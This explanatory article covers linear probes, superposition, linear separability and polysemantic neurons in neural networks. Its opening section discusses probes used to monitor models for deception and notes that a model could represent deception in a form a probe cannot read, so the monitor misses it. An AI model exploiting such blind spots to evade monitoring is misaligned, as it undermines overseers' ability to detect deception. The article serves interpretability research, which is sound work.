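# What Linear Probes and Single Neurons Miss When Features Are in Superposition

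## Probes, features and superposition

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to find out whether the network represents some concept, such as "this sentence is in the past tense" or "this statement is true". Researchers first used probes to study networks and now also use them to supervise networks. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes linear probes as a standard tool that is increasingly used to monitor for toxicity, truthfulness or deception.

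Suppose that a developer fits a probe for deception and the probe scores at chance. The model may lack the concept, or it may represent deception in a form that this kind of classifier cannot read. In the second case, the developer has a monitor that will miss deception. Which explanation is likelier depends on how networks store concepts, and in particular on whether a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Researchers call this kind of storage *superposition*.

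### Activations, directions and the probe formula

A network processes an input in a series of layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of d numbers called the *activation vector*, h. In a language model, it produces one such vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each entry in h is the activation of one neuron, so d is the number of neurons, or dimensions. A typical d for a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is 4,096.

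It helps to think of h as a point in a space with d axes, one per neuron. A *direction* in that space is a fixed recipe of neurons, say three parts of neuron 5 to four parts of neuron 80. Reading h along a direction means multiplying each entry of h by its weight in the recipe and adding up the products. A *linear probe* does exactly this and then adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

Here w is the list of d weights and b is the constant. A score above zero counts as "concept present" and a score below zero as "concept absent". The points that score exactly zero form a hyperplane, which is a line when d = 2 and a plane when d = 3. So a probe can classify every activation correctly only if some hyperplane has all the activations with the concept on one side and all those without it on the other. The two sets are then called *linearly separable*. Using a single neuron as the probe is the special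 case in which every weight but one is zero.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The network does not change. The usual training objective is convex, meaning that it has no local optima worse than the best one, so poor performance is rarely due to the optimizer.

A probe with thousands of weights and few training examples can score well on those examples by memorizing their labels, so researchers measure its accuracy on examples they held out. These normally come from the same source as the training examples, so a probe can do well on them and still fail an *out-of-distribution (OOD) test*, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as data with familiar features in new combinations.

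### What a score came to mean

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The linear version and the name "probe" come mainly from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted softmax(Wh + b), the formula above extended to many classes, at each layer of image classifiers. They compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places without disturbing anything. In ResNet-50, a deep image network, the probes' error at naming the object in a picture fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

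Probe scores can improve with depth even though each layer computes its output from the layer before it and so cannot add information about the picture. Alain and Bengio explained that a probe measures how conveniently the network has arranged the information for a linear classifier, not how much information there is. They compared a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw hexadecimal digits. The digits hold more information, but a reader in danger could recognize the lion in time only from the photograph. A low score at an early layer therefore cannot show that the information is missing there, since any information in later layers must have passed through it.

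That caution got lost. In the language research that followed, Belinkov found, people took a high score to mean that a representation was of good quality, or that the information in it was readable, often without defining either word. Some took it as evidence of how the model does its task. And they took a low score to mean absence: "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state", as Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema put it in 2018. (Adi and colleagues had hedged a little more, allowing that the property might just not be there "in a useful way".)

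### The additive model

To see where the inference from low score to absence breaks down, one needs a picture of how h comes about. The usual one starts from *features*. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network may encode, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". Let there be n features with values f₁ to fₙ, where zero means that the feature is absent. The additive model is then

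h = f₁·w₁ + f₂·w₂ + … + fₙ·wₙ

In a *linear representation*, each feature i has its own direction wᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value. The directions wᵢ belong to the network, while the w in the probe formula is a list of numbers that the researcher fits, and it need not match wᵢ. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the features themselves need not be simple. For example, the network may take many nonlinear steps to work out that a text is in French, and only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, is a scaled sum.

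Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added an image network's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's activation vector for a picture of both. The same method worked with real photographs of a dog and a cat, but it did not work when they added raw pixels instead of activation vectors.

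The additive model may not hold for every feature. Language models appear to represent the days of the week around a circle, for example, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. But the additive model is the right assumption for judging linear probes because it favours them most. If probes have problems even when every feature is a direction, those problems can't be explained by more complicated geometry.

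### Five directions in a plane

When n is no larger than d, the network can give every feature a direction at right angles to all the others. If each direction has length 1, reading h along wᵢ then returns exactly fᵢ. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. *Superposition* means storing features along overlapping directions, typically because n exceeds d. *Interference* is the contribution that other active features make to the readout of one feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that some method be able to recover the features to a stated accuracy, since otherwise any set of overlapping directions would qualify, even if the features couldn't be recovered from it.

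For example, five arrows of length 1 on a sheet of paper (n = 5, d = 2) can point from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. The arrows are numbered in order around the circle. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, the cosine of the angle. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. Other layouts change how much each pair overlaps, but none removes all the overlap, because a sheet of paper has only two perpendicular directions.

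Now switch some features on, each with value 1, and read h along all five arrows:

| Active features | Arrow 1 | Arrow 2 | Arrow 3 | Arrow 4 | Arrow 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, it distorts the other readings, but counting a feature as present only when its reading is above 0.5 still gives the right answer for all five. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the same rule gives the wrong answer for three of the five, with features 1 and 3 counted as absent and feature 2 as present. Arrows 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.62 that lies exactly along arrow 2. If feature 2 can take the value 0.62 by itself, that input produces the same h as features 1 and 3 together, and no method can tell the two inputs apart from h alone.

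The scheme works when features are *sparse*, meaning that the number active at once, k, is small compared with n. Suppose that each of the five features is active on half of all inputs, independently of the rest. When one of them is on, the other four are all off only 6% of the time, so it usually collides with at least one other. If each is active on 1% of inputs, the figure rises to 96%. Each collision does as much damage as before, but collisions are now rare, and the network can represent five features in the space that would otherwise hold two.

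Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce this trade-off. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, using a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) to filter out some of the interference. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

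Real layers have far more dimensions than a sheet of paper. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, and at d = 4,096 a well-spread set of directions can have overlaps of only about 1/64. Interference from a single feature is then small, but interference from many features can add up, so k matters as much as n. It remains unproven whether large language models work this way. They do contain many neurons that respond to several unrelated features, as superposition predicts, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise without superposition, which they still class as a hypothesis.

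### Ways of reading features back

A linear probe cannot always recover a feature that is stored as a direction. A feature is *linearly accessible* if some linear function of h recovers its value to a stated accuracy. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes this property from linear representation; earlier writers had often treated the two as the same. Whether a feature is recoverable depends on the *decoder class*, the family of functions allowed for recovering it: linear functions, linear functions followed by a threshold or ReLU, sparse optimization, or arbitrary functions.

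*Sparse coding* is the main example of sparse optimization. Given a dictionary of candidate directions, it runs a new search for each activation vector h to find a sum of only a few directions that reproduces h. The limit to a few matters because different sums can produce the same vector. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with colours. If red, green and blue are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, a dark red lands on the same point as a medium salmon. Salmon needs all three colours, so allowing at most two to be active leaves dark red as the only answer.

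A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) also expresses an activation h as a sparse sum of directions, but without a separate search for each h. It is a network trained on a large set of unlabelled activations to learn both a dictionary of directions and a fixed formula for choosing among them, so it can process any h in one forward pass. This makes it practical for large models, but *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that the formula depends on the training data, whereas sparse coding with a given dictionary solves for each activation separately.

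All of this concerns single features, but many of the concepts people care about combine several. A *combined concept* is defined by a function of several features, such as "A and B", "exactly one of A and B", or "the circle is the red one" in a picture with several shapes. Combined concepts far outnumber the features they come from, since a thousand features make almost half a million pairs.

### Understating and overstating

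When a linear probe fails to find a feature, a reader may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) recounts the best-known near miss, from a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a small language model trained on move records of the board game Othello. The model represented the board linearly, but probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone", as seen by the player about to move, reached 99% at a middle layer. Colour depends on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is. A stone is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move.

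A low linear-probe score is still some evidence that a concept is absent from a model's activations. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear probes with small multi-layer probes on a range of concepts in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. On the concepts where linear probes scored near chance, the multi-layer probes did too, so the linear probes had not missed an easy nonlinear signal. The failure of both probes strengthens the case for absence but doesn't prove it, because a small multi-layer probe is only one decoder trained on limited data.

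The opposite mistake is to take a probe's success as proof that the model has the concept or uses it. The probe may be detecting something correlated with the concept, as word frequency is with part of speech. Probes can even succeed on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Careful researchers therefore compare their scores with those from untrained networks or from probes trained on random labels.

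A model may not act on what a probe finds, even when the concept is in its activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used an SAE to split a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped only about 12% with those that the model's behaviour was most sensitive to. Deleting features that were in both groups flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features in the probe's group alone and 1% for random features. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar and Prasad (2026) found a similar gap in arithmetic. They could decode nearly every concept they tried, but the decoded directions overlapped heavily across concepts, so a good score did not show which concept the probe had found.

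How much this matters depends on the purpose. Explaining a model's answers requires the features that produce them. But as Barez and colleagues observe, a signal that reliably accompanies bad behaviour is enough to detect it, whether or not the signal helps cause it.

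## Linear separability and the concepts for which it holds

Linear separability depends on the concept as well as the network. If a network stores only A and B, along separate directions, then "A and B" is linearly separable and "exactly one of A and B" is not, whichever directions the network uses.

### The convex-hull test

Call the activations with the concept P and those without it Q. In symbols, P and Q are linearly separable if there are weights w and a constant b such that

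w·h + b > 0 for every h in P, and w·h + b < 0 for every h in Q.

Finding one suitable w proves that two sets are separable. Proving that they aren't is harder, because we can't try every w. The usual tool is the *convex hull* of a set of points, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls have no point in common.

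The proof starts from the fact that the score of a weighted average of points is the weighted average of their scores. If every point of P scores above zero and every point of Q scores below zero, the same is true throughout their respective hulls, so the hulls cannot share a point. Conversely, if the hulls do not intersect, the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the shortest line segment between them separates P from Q.

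A linear probe can fail with as few as three points on a line. Suppose a network stores only temperature, along one direction. A linear probe can pick out "hot" or "cold", but not "lukewarm", because a lukewarm activation is an average of a cold one and a hot one.

### AND, OR and exclusive-or

Let A and B be features with value 0 or 1. Their four combinations are the corners of a square, and a linear rule gives each corner the score w₁A + w₂B + b. The score A + B − 1.5 is positive only when both features are present, so AND is separable. The score A + B − 0.5 is positive when at least one is present, so OR is separable too.

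Exclusive-or, "exactly one of A and B", would need all of the following:

- neither present: b < 0
- only A present: w₁ + b > 0
- only B present: w₂ + b > 0
- both present: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the first and last lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, but adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no weights and bias satisfy all four. The convex-hull test gives the same answer because the two diagonals of the square cross at its centre.

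Extra dimensions alone don't make the exclusive-or of A and B linearly separable. If the network adds one direction for A and another for B to a baseline activation, the activations for the four combinations form a parallelogram in any number of dimensions. One diagonal joins the two cases where the exclusive-or is true, and the other joins the two where it is false. The diagonals cross, so no hyperplane can separate the true cases from the false ones. Some linear probes do read an exclusive-or in language models, but they must be using something in the activation beyond those two directions.

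A linear probe can fail to compute the XOR of two binary features and still score 75%. If the four combinations of the features are equally common, a probe that computes OR instead gets three of them right. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* therefore treated 75% as the score to beat.

With two features, all of the 16 possible rules are linearly separable except exclusive-or and its negation. The separable share falls quickly as features are added, to 104 of the 256 rules on three features and only 1,882 of the 65,536 rules on four. The separable rules still include many that people care about, such as "all of these", "any of these" and "at least three of these".

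### Labels that mean nothing

Probes have the opposite problem too, which is that they can separate labels with no meaning at all. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often this happens. For p points in d dimensions, the number of ways to label them that some hyperplane can reproduce is

2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, d)],

where C(p−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from p−1. The points must be in *general position*, meaning that they line up no more than they have to: no three on a line in a plane, no four on a plane in ordinary space, and so on. This version of the formula, from *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013), allows the constant b. Many texts, including *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), count only hyperplanes through the origin, and their sum stops one term earlier.

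Dividing the formula by 2^p, the total number of labellings, gives the share that are separable, which equals the chance of getting at most d heads in p−1 fair coin tosses. For the four corners of the square, this is the chance of at most two heads in three tosses, or 7/8, which matches the 14 separable labellings out of 16. For the eight corners of a cube, the formula gives 128 separable labellings, more than the true 104, because each face has four corners in one plane. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that points not in general position always have fewer separable labellings.

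If p is no larger than d + 1, getting at most d heads is certain. So if the training points are in general position and there are no more of them than dimensions, *every* labelling is separable.

The probes in the LessWrong discussion ran on Llama-2-13B, whose activation vectors have 5,120 entries. They were trained on 2,400 statements about cities, which were 80% of two sets of 1,500, one of them negated. Because there are fewer training points than dimensions, some hyperplane fits each of the roughly 10^722 possible labellings, including random ones. Perfect training accuracy would therefore provide no information about Llama. It would become informative only with far more data, since half of all labellings are separable at 10,242 statements and practically none are at 12,000. This is the rule of thumb in *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), that a hyperplane can separate about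 twice as many random patterns as there are dimensions.

General position is a weak condition, though real activations are not random points and may not satisfy it. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that several common random distributions satisfy it with certainty, and that if the data lie in a smaller subspace, Cover's formula still works with the dimension of that subspace. Activations often lie close to a small subspace but not exactly in it. Every dimension in which they vary, however slightly, then counts fully in the formula, and a probe can use that slight variation to memorize labels.

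So only accuracy on held-out examples is informative, and only if the split is sound. Some held-out accuracies in the LessWrong experiments were well below 50%, although a probe that has learned nothing should score about 50%. The author attributed this to splitting a balanced dataset. If the training set happened to contain too many true statements about India, the held-out 20% had to contain too many false ones. A probe that learned to label statements about India as true would then do worse than guessing.

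If the train/test split is sound, a probe trained on meaningless labels should perform at chance. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes could tell two categories of words apart, then shuffled the words between the categories and repeated the test. The error rate rose to 0.5, which is chance level.

### When a simple concept stays separable

Under the additive model, a simple concept has a perfect linear probe if the map from feature values to activations is *injective*, meaning that different feature values always give different activations. The model is h = Wf, where f is the list of the n feature values and W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ. The map is injective when n is no larger than d and no direction is a weighted sum of the others. W then has a *left inverse*, a matrix L such that Lh = f for every f.

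Now take any label that is linear in the features, meaning that the sign of v·f + c decides it for some weights v and constant c. Then

v·f + c = v·(Lh) + c = (Lᵀv)·h + c.

The right-hand side is a linear probe on h that gives each input the same score as the original rule. So the concepts "French", "French and angry" and "at least three of these five warning signs" remain linearly separable in the activations.

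Any linear probe on h = Wf is also a linear rule on f, because w·h + b = (Wᵀw)·f + b. So if a concept is not linearly separable in the features, an additive representation cannot make it so.

The feature directions need not be perpendicular. Garg and colleagues give the example of overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy". Suppose the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat then has the activation (1.6, 0.8). Reading it along the cat direction gives 1.6 instead of the correct value of 1, because the happy direction contributes 0.6. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, because it is perpendicular to the happy direction. A trained probe therefore need not point along the feature it reads.

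The correction makes the probe more sensitive to noise. The weights (1, −0.75) have length 1.25, so random noise in the activation affects the probe's output 1.25 times as much as it would for a probe of length 1. If the two directions overlapped by 0.99, the factor would be about 7. Typical overlaps in language models appear much smaller. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed one direction for each of 1,036 concepts, and the median overlap between "warmth vs coldness" and the others was 0.163, with related concepts overlapping more. Cancelling one overlap of 0.163 adds about 1% to the probe's length. Cancelling a thousand at once can add much more, and when n exceeds d, no left inverse exists.

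### What the next layer needs

All this assumes that features are directions, and there is an argument that training should make them so. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of h, adds a constant and applies a nonlinearity. Before the nonlinearity, it is a linear probe. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that a neuron can respond directly to a feature that has its own direction, but can't do so "in a single step" if the network encodes the feature nonlinearly, so the network needs another layer to decode it.

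This argument is good but narrow, because it covers only what the next layer needs to read in one step. A feature that matters only five layers later could be stored in a form that is harder to read until then, and a feature that the network never uses need not be readable at all. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks could use nonlinear codes that take several layers to read, though they expect such codes to be inefficient.

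If the argument is right, a concept should be easiest to read shortly before the network uses it. Results from layer-by-layer probes are loosely consistent with this. In Gemma-2-2B, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* found that truthfulness was strongest in the middle layers, and toxicity and sentiment in later ones. The score for a reasoning concept dipped below its starting level between layers 6 and 14, then recovered. In Pythia-6.9B, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that a linearly readable truth signal builds up gradually across many layers. But neither result establishes when the model uses the concept.

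Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) ran a more direct test in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning nested logical expressions with up to 31 operators, which it solved one operator at a time in writing, so they knew when it needed each intermediate result. With 256 expressions and thousands of activation dimensions, the true and false cases were almost certain to be linearly separable throughout, by Cover's count. They therefore measured how *easily* the cases could be separated, by finding how many random dimensions they had to keep for the two groups to remain separable. For 256 points with random labels, this number is about 128 on average, and a lower number means the groups are easier to separate.

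By this measure, the truth value of an operator became much easier to separate just before the model wrote it down. Separability then fell back to its baseline and rose again, by less, when the model needed the value for a later step. The researchers saw the same pattern in a task about applicants' ages and incomes, and in two other models, although one of these, gpt-oss-20b, got every step right on only two thirds of the expressions.

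That supports the argument about the next layer, including its limits. However, ordinary trained probes remained accurate long after each pulse had passed, so they could still find the intermediate results in the activations when the model had no immediate use for them.

### Separable is not the same as usable

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several meanings of "linearly represented" as applied to a feature. The weakest is bare separability, which requires only that some readout vector r gives every input with the feature a higher score than every input without it. The scores can otherwise take any values, and the gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small.

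Their preferred definition sets a fixed error ε. For every input, the readout must land within ε of the feature's true value of 0 or 1:

|r·h − f| < ε.

This is linear accessibility in the sense of Garg and colleagues. If ε is below 0.5, it implies separability, with a guaranteed gap of at least 1 − 2ε. (A third definition follows the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. It puts a ReLU after the readout and asks only that the error be small on average, so the readout may be badly wrong on rare inputs.)

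Recovery at a fixed error allows the next layer to build on the result. Suppose that a layer reads A and B to within 0.1 each, and one neuron computes

ReLU(reading of A + reading of B − 1).

When both features are present, the result is between 0.8 and 1.2. Otherwise it is at most 0.2. So the neuron computes AND to within 0.2, and a later layer can use its output in the same way. The possible error doubles with each step, but a network can remove it. For example, 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75) turns every x below 0.25 into exactly 0 and every x above 0.75 into exactly 1. Hänni and colleagues designed layers that do this kind of correction for features in superposition, which lets them chain many logical steps.

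Linear separability alone does not guarantee this. Suppose inputs x₁ and x₂ can take any value between −1 and 1, A means "x₁ is positive", and B means "x₂ is positive". Each feature is linearly separable, but we can no longer tell whether both are present by adding the two readings. Readings of 1.0 and −0.5 add up to 0.5, as do 0.25 and 0.25, but both features are present only in the second case.

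A single layer of ReLU neurons can make AND separable in this example, although Hänni and colleagues state that none can. The smaller of the two inputs is positive exactly when both are, and a layer can compute it as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Their proof does support a slightly weaker result, that no layer can recover AND to within a fixed error below 0.5. For example, AND is true for the input (0.001, 1) and false for (−0.001, 1), so with an allowed error of ε = 0.1 the output has to change by at least 0.8 over a distance of 0.002, which is a slope of 400. The required slope grows without limit as such pairs get closer together, but any given network has a maximum slope.

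A feature can remain linearly separable after the next layer even as the gap between the two classes shrinks toward zero, and then a little noise or interference is enough to change the classification. A probe's accuracy measures only which side of the boundary each example falls on. Testing whether a later layer could use the feature in further computation also requires measuring how tightly the scores cluster around two values.

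### Days of the week

Some properties of the input have more than two values, and a network can store them in a shape that no single direction captures. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They took the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned, grouped similar ones together, and plotted the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In both models, the days of the week and the months each appeared in order around a circle. The years of the twentieth century also formed a circle in GPT-2.

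A feature with several dimensions might be only a combination of several ordinary features. To exclude such cases, Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for instance, could be two independent features, but the coordinates of a point on a circle can't be, because each limits the values the other can take.

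The seven days sit roughly at the corners of a regular heptagon. If the heptagon's corners lie on a circle of radius 1 and we project them onto the direction of Monday, Monday scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday score 0.62, and the other days score less. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the other six days, and the same works for every other day. If a researcher trains one probe per day, all seven will succeed.

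Seven linear probes, one for each day of the week, would all succeed whether the model arranged the days in a circle or gave each day its own unrelated direction. Their success therefore can't show that the days form a circle, or that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. Probes for groups of days can distinguish the two arrangements. With seven unrelated directions, all 128 ways to label each day as in or out of a group are linearly separable. On the circle, a line can separate only an unbroken run of days, such as the weekend, from the rest. There are 42 such runs, plus "all days" and "no days", and the total of 44 matches Cover's formula for seven points in a plane.

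Labels that pick out alternating days, such as "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", are not among the 44. The line segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the one from Tuesday to Thursday, so the convex hulls of the two classes overlap, as they do for exclusive-or. A line can classify at most five of the seven days correctly for this label.

Linear readouts can still recover the circle if the researcher knows what to look for. Engels and colleagues fitted two readouts together, one for the cosine and one for the sine of the day's position on the circle. They accept that these features are linear in the sense that each lies within a small linear subspace. The features are nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

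The points also do not lie exactly in a plane. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced the circles to patterns of word co-occurrence. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that in simple word-embedding models this makes each coordinate a wave around the calendar. The slowest waves complete one cycle a year and produce the circle, while the faster waves, called higher harmonics, add ripples in further dimensions. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured this in word embeddings for the months from 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. They also found a second circle that runs through the year twice. Together, the two circles bend the ring into the shape of a Pringle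 crisp.

These extra dimensions let a probe separate labels that switch between "yes" and "no" more often. A sum of waves with at most m cycles around the circle crosses zero at most 2m times, so each harmonic allows two more switches. The label "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" switches six times in a week and needs the third harmonic. "Even-numbered month" switches twelve times in a year and needs the sixth. In the formula that Karkada and colleagues derived, higher harmonics are weaker. A probe for alternating days may therefore succeed on the full activation vector, but only by relying on a weak signal.

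Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle in computation. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the activation to another day's place on the circle. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer's activation at that token, so the models do use the circle to represent the day. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B then calculates the answer by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, with the same 28 neurons that it uses for plain addition problems, and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result into a plain addition prompt, the model usually answered with the sum, and never with a month.

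The sum has its own circular code, with periods suited to decimal numbers, including 2, 5 and 10. The period of 2 encodes whether the sum is even or odd. Since a year has an even number of months, the answer month is even-numbered exactly when the sum is even. A linear probe at that point should therefore be able to separate even-numbered answers from odd-numbered ones, which is impossible in the plane of the calendar circle. Whether a label is separable can thus depend on the layer and the token, even within one model and for one set of months.

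It is not clear how common multi-dimensional features are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 and could interpret only a few as multi-dimensional features. They did not know whether others were hard to recognize, had too many dimensions for their method, or did not exist.

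## What a single neuron shows about a representation

A single neuron is a linear probe restricted to one axis. Its boundary between "present" and "absent" must be perpendicular to that axis, whereas a full probe's boundary can have any orientation. A concept is linearly separable if one neuron separates it from its absence, but it can also be linearly separable when no single neuron does this.

### Lipstick and wild boars

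A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated features and *monosemantic* if it responds to only one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples of polysemantic neurons, which Dreyer and colleagues found near the end of the image network ResNet-50. One responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

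What counts as "unrelated" is partly subjective. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons probably represents cutlery. Automatic scores can be wrong about this in language models, where one word may have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that standard scores flagged many neurons as polysemantic, but about 57% of the input pairs that activated them shared a word form and did not involve truly different concepts. That figure is for inputs containing words with several meanings, so it may be lower for ordinary text.

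### Rotation, superposition and accident

A neuron can be polysemantic for at least three reasons. The simplest is that the features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons might store features A and B along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are the two axes turned by 45 degrees.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 0.71 × (neuron 1 + neuron 2) | 0.71 × (neuron 1 − neuron 2) |
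|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron responds to both features. Neuron 1 gives the same reading for A alone as for B alone, and neuron 2 gives the same reading for both as for neither. If the four cases are equally common, no threshold on either neuron correctly identifies A or B more than 75% of the time. The linear probes in the last two columns, however, recover A and B exactly. There are as many dimensions as features and no interference, so this isn't superposition. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by feature directions rather than neurons.

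Whether anything discourages such rotations depends on the layer. In a transformer, an *MLP layer* multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each resulting number separately, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. The matrices that read the residual stream could undo any rotation of it, so its axes have no special status. The axes inside the MLP do, because two features that share a neuron go through the same nonlinearity together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the word "neuron" only for the numbers just after the nonlinearity.

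The choice of axes matters a lot in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of units that keep Llama 3.1 8B's verbs in agreement with their subjects ("the parents are") when every other unit is fixed at its average value. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output entries, which are weighted sums of those neurons. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons were enough for almost the full effect.

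Superposition is the second cause. In the pentagon example, two neurons store five features, and however we turn the pentagon, at least one neuron must respond to several features. Gurnee and colleagues point out that we can see polysemanticity by looking at one neuron, but to establish superposition we must show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons.

The third cause is chance during training, which can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are neurons to spare. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this *incidental polysemanticity*. Before training, each feature is by chance tied slightly more strongly to one neuron than to the others. If training favours sparse activations, the feature gradually comes to be represented by that neuron alone. With n features and d neurons, two given features start out most strongly tied to the same neuron with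 probability 1/d. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n²/(2d) pairs collide in this way. In their toy network, a collision lasted only if the two features pushed the neuron in opposite directions, which happens half the time. That predicts about n²/(4d) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the prediction is 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096, and the trained networks roughly followed the formula.

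Each training input in that experiment contained only one feature, so the sharing never hurt the network's performance. If two such features occurred together at equal strength, they would cancel out, and no probe could distinguish that input from one with neither feature. Networks trained on features that often occur together would probably avoid many of these collisions. Sharing can also reduce performance in other settings. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) used 512 features and found that the initial biases affected how polysemantic a network became. Among networks with more neurons than features, the more monosemantic ones performed better.

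### Four codes for coloured shapes

Even a monosemantic neuron can mislead, because the feature it represents may not be the one the researcher has in mind. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, shows this with four codes for coloured shapes, borrowed from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Neurons in these codes are either on or off. Suppose that there are four colours and four shapes, and that the network sees one object at a time:

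| Code | Neurons | Features in the code | What one neuron responds to | What a linear probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 16 colour-shape pairs | One pair, such as "red square" | Any set of pairs, including "red" |
| Compositional | 8 | 4 colours and 4 shapes | One colour or one shape | Every colour, shape and pair |
| Mixed | 6 | 4 colours and 4 shapes, in superposition | Several colours or several shapes | Every colour and shape |
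| Dense | 4 | 16 colour-shape pairs, in superposition | Eight unrelated pairs | Every pair, but few colours or shapes |

In the local code, a probe for "red" works perfectly because it can add up the four neurons for red objects. Olah argues that the code still has no "red" feature. A red square and a red circle share no active neuron, and the probe's training labels are what group them together. If the network learned a new object, such as a red star, the local code would give it its own neuron. The old probe gives that neuron no weight, so it would miss the star. In the compositional code, the star would activate the same "red" neuron as every other red object.

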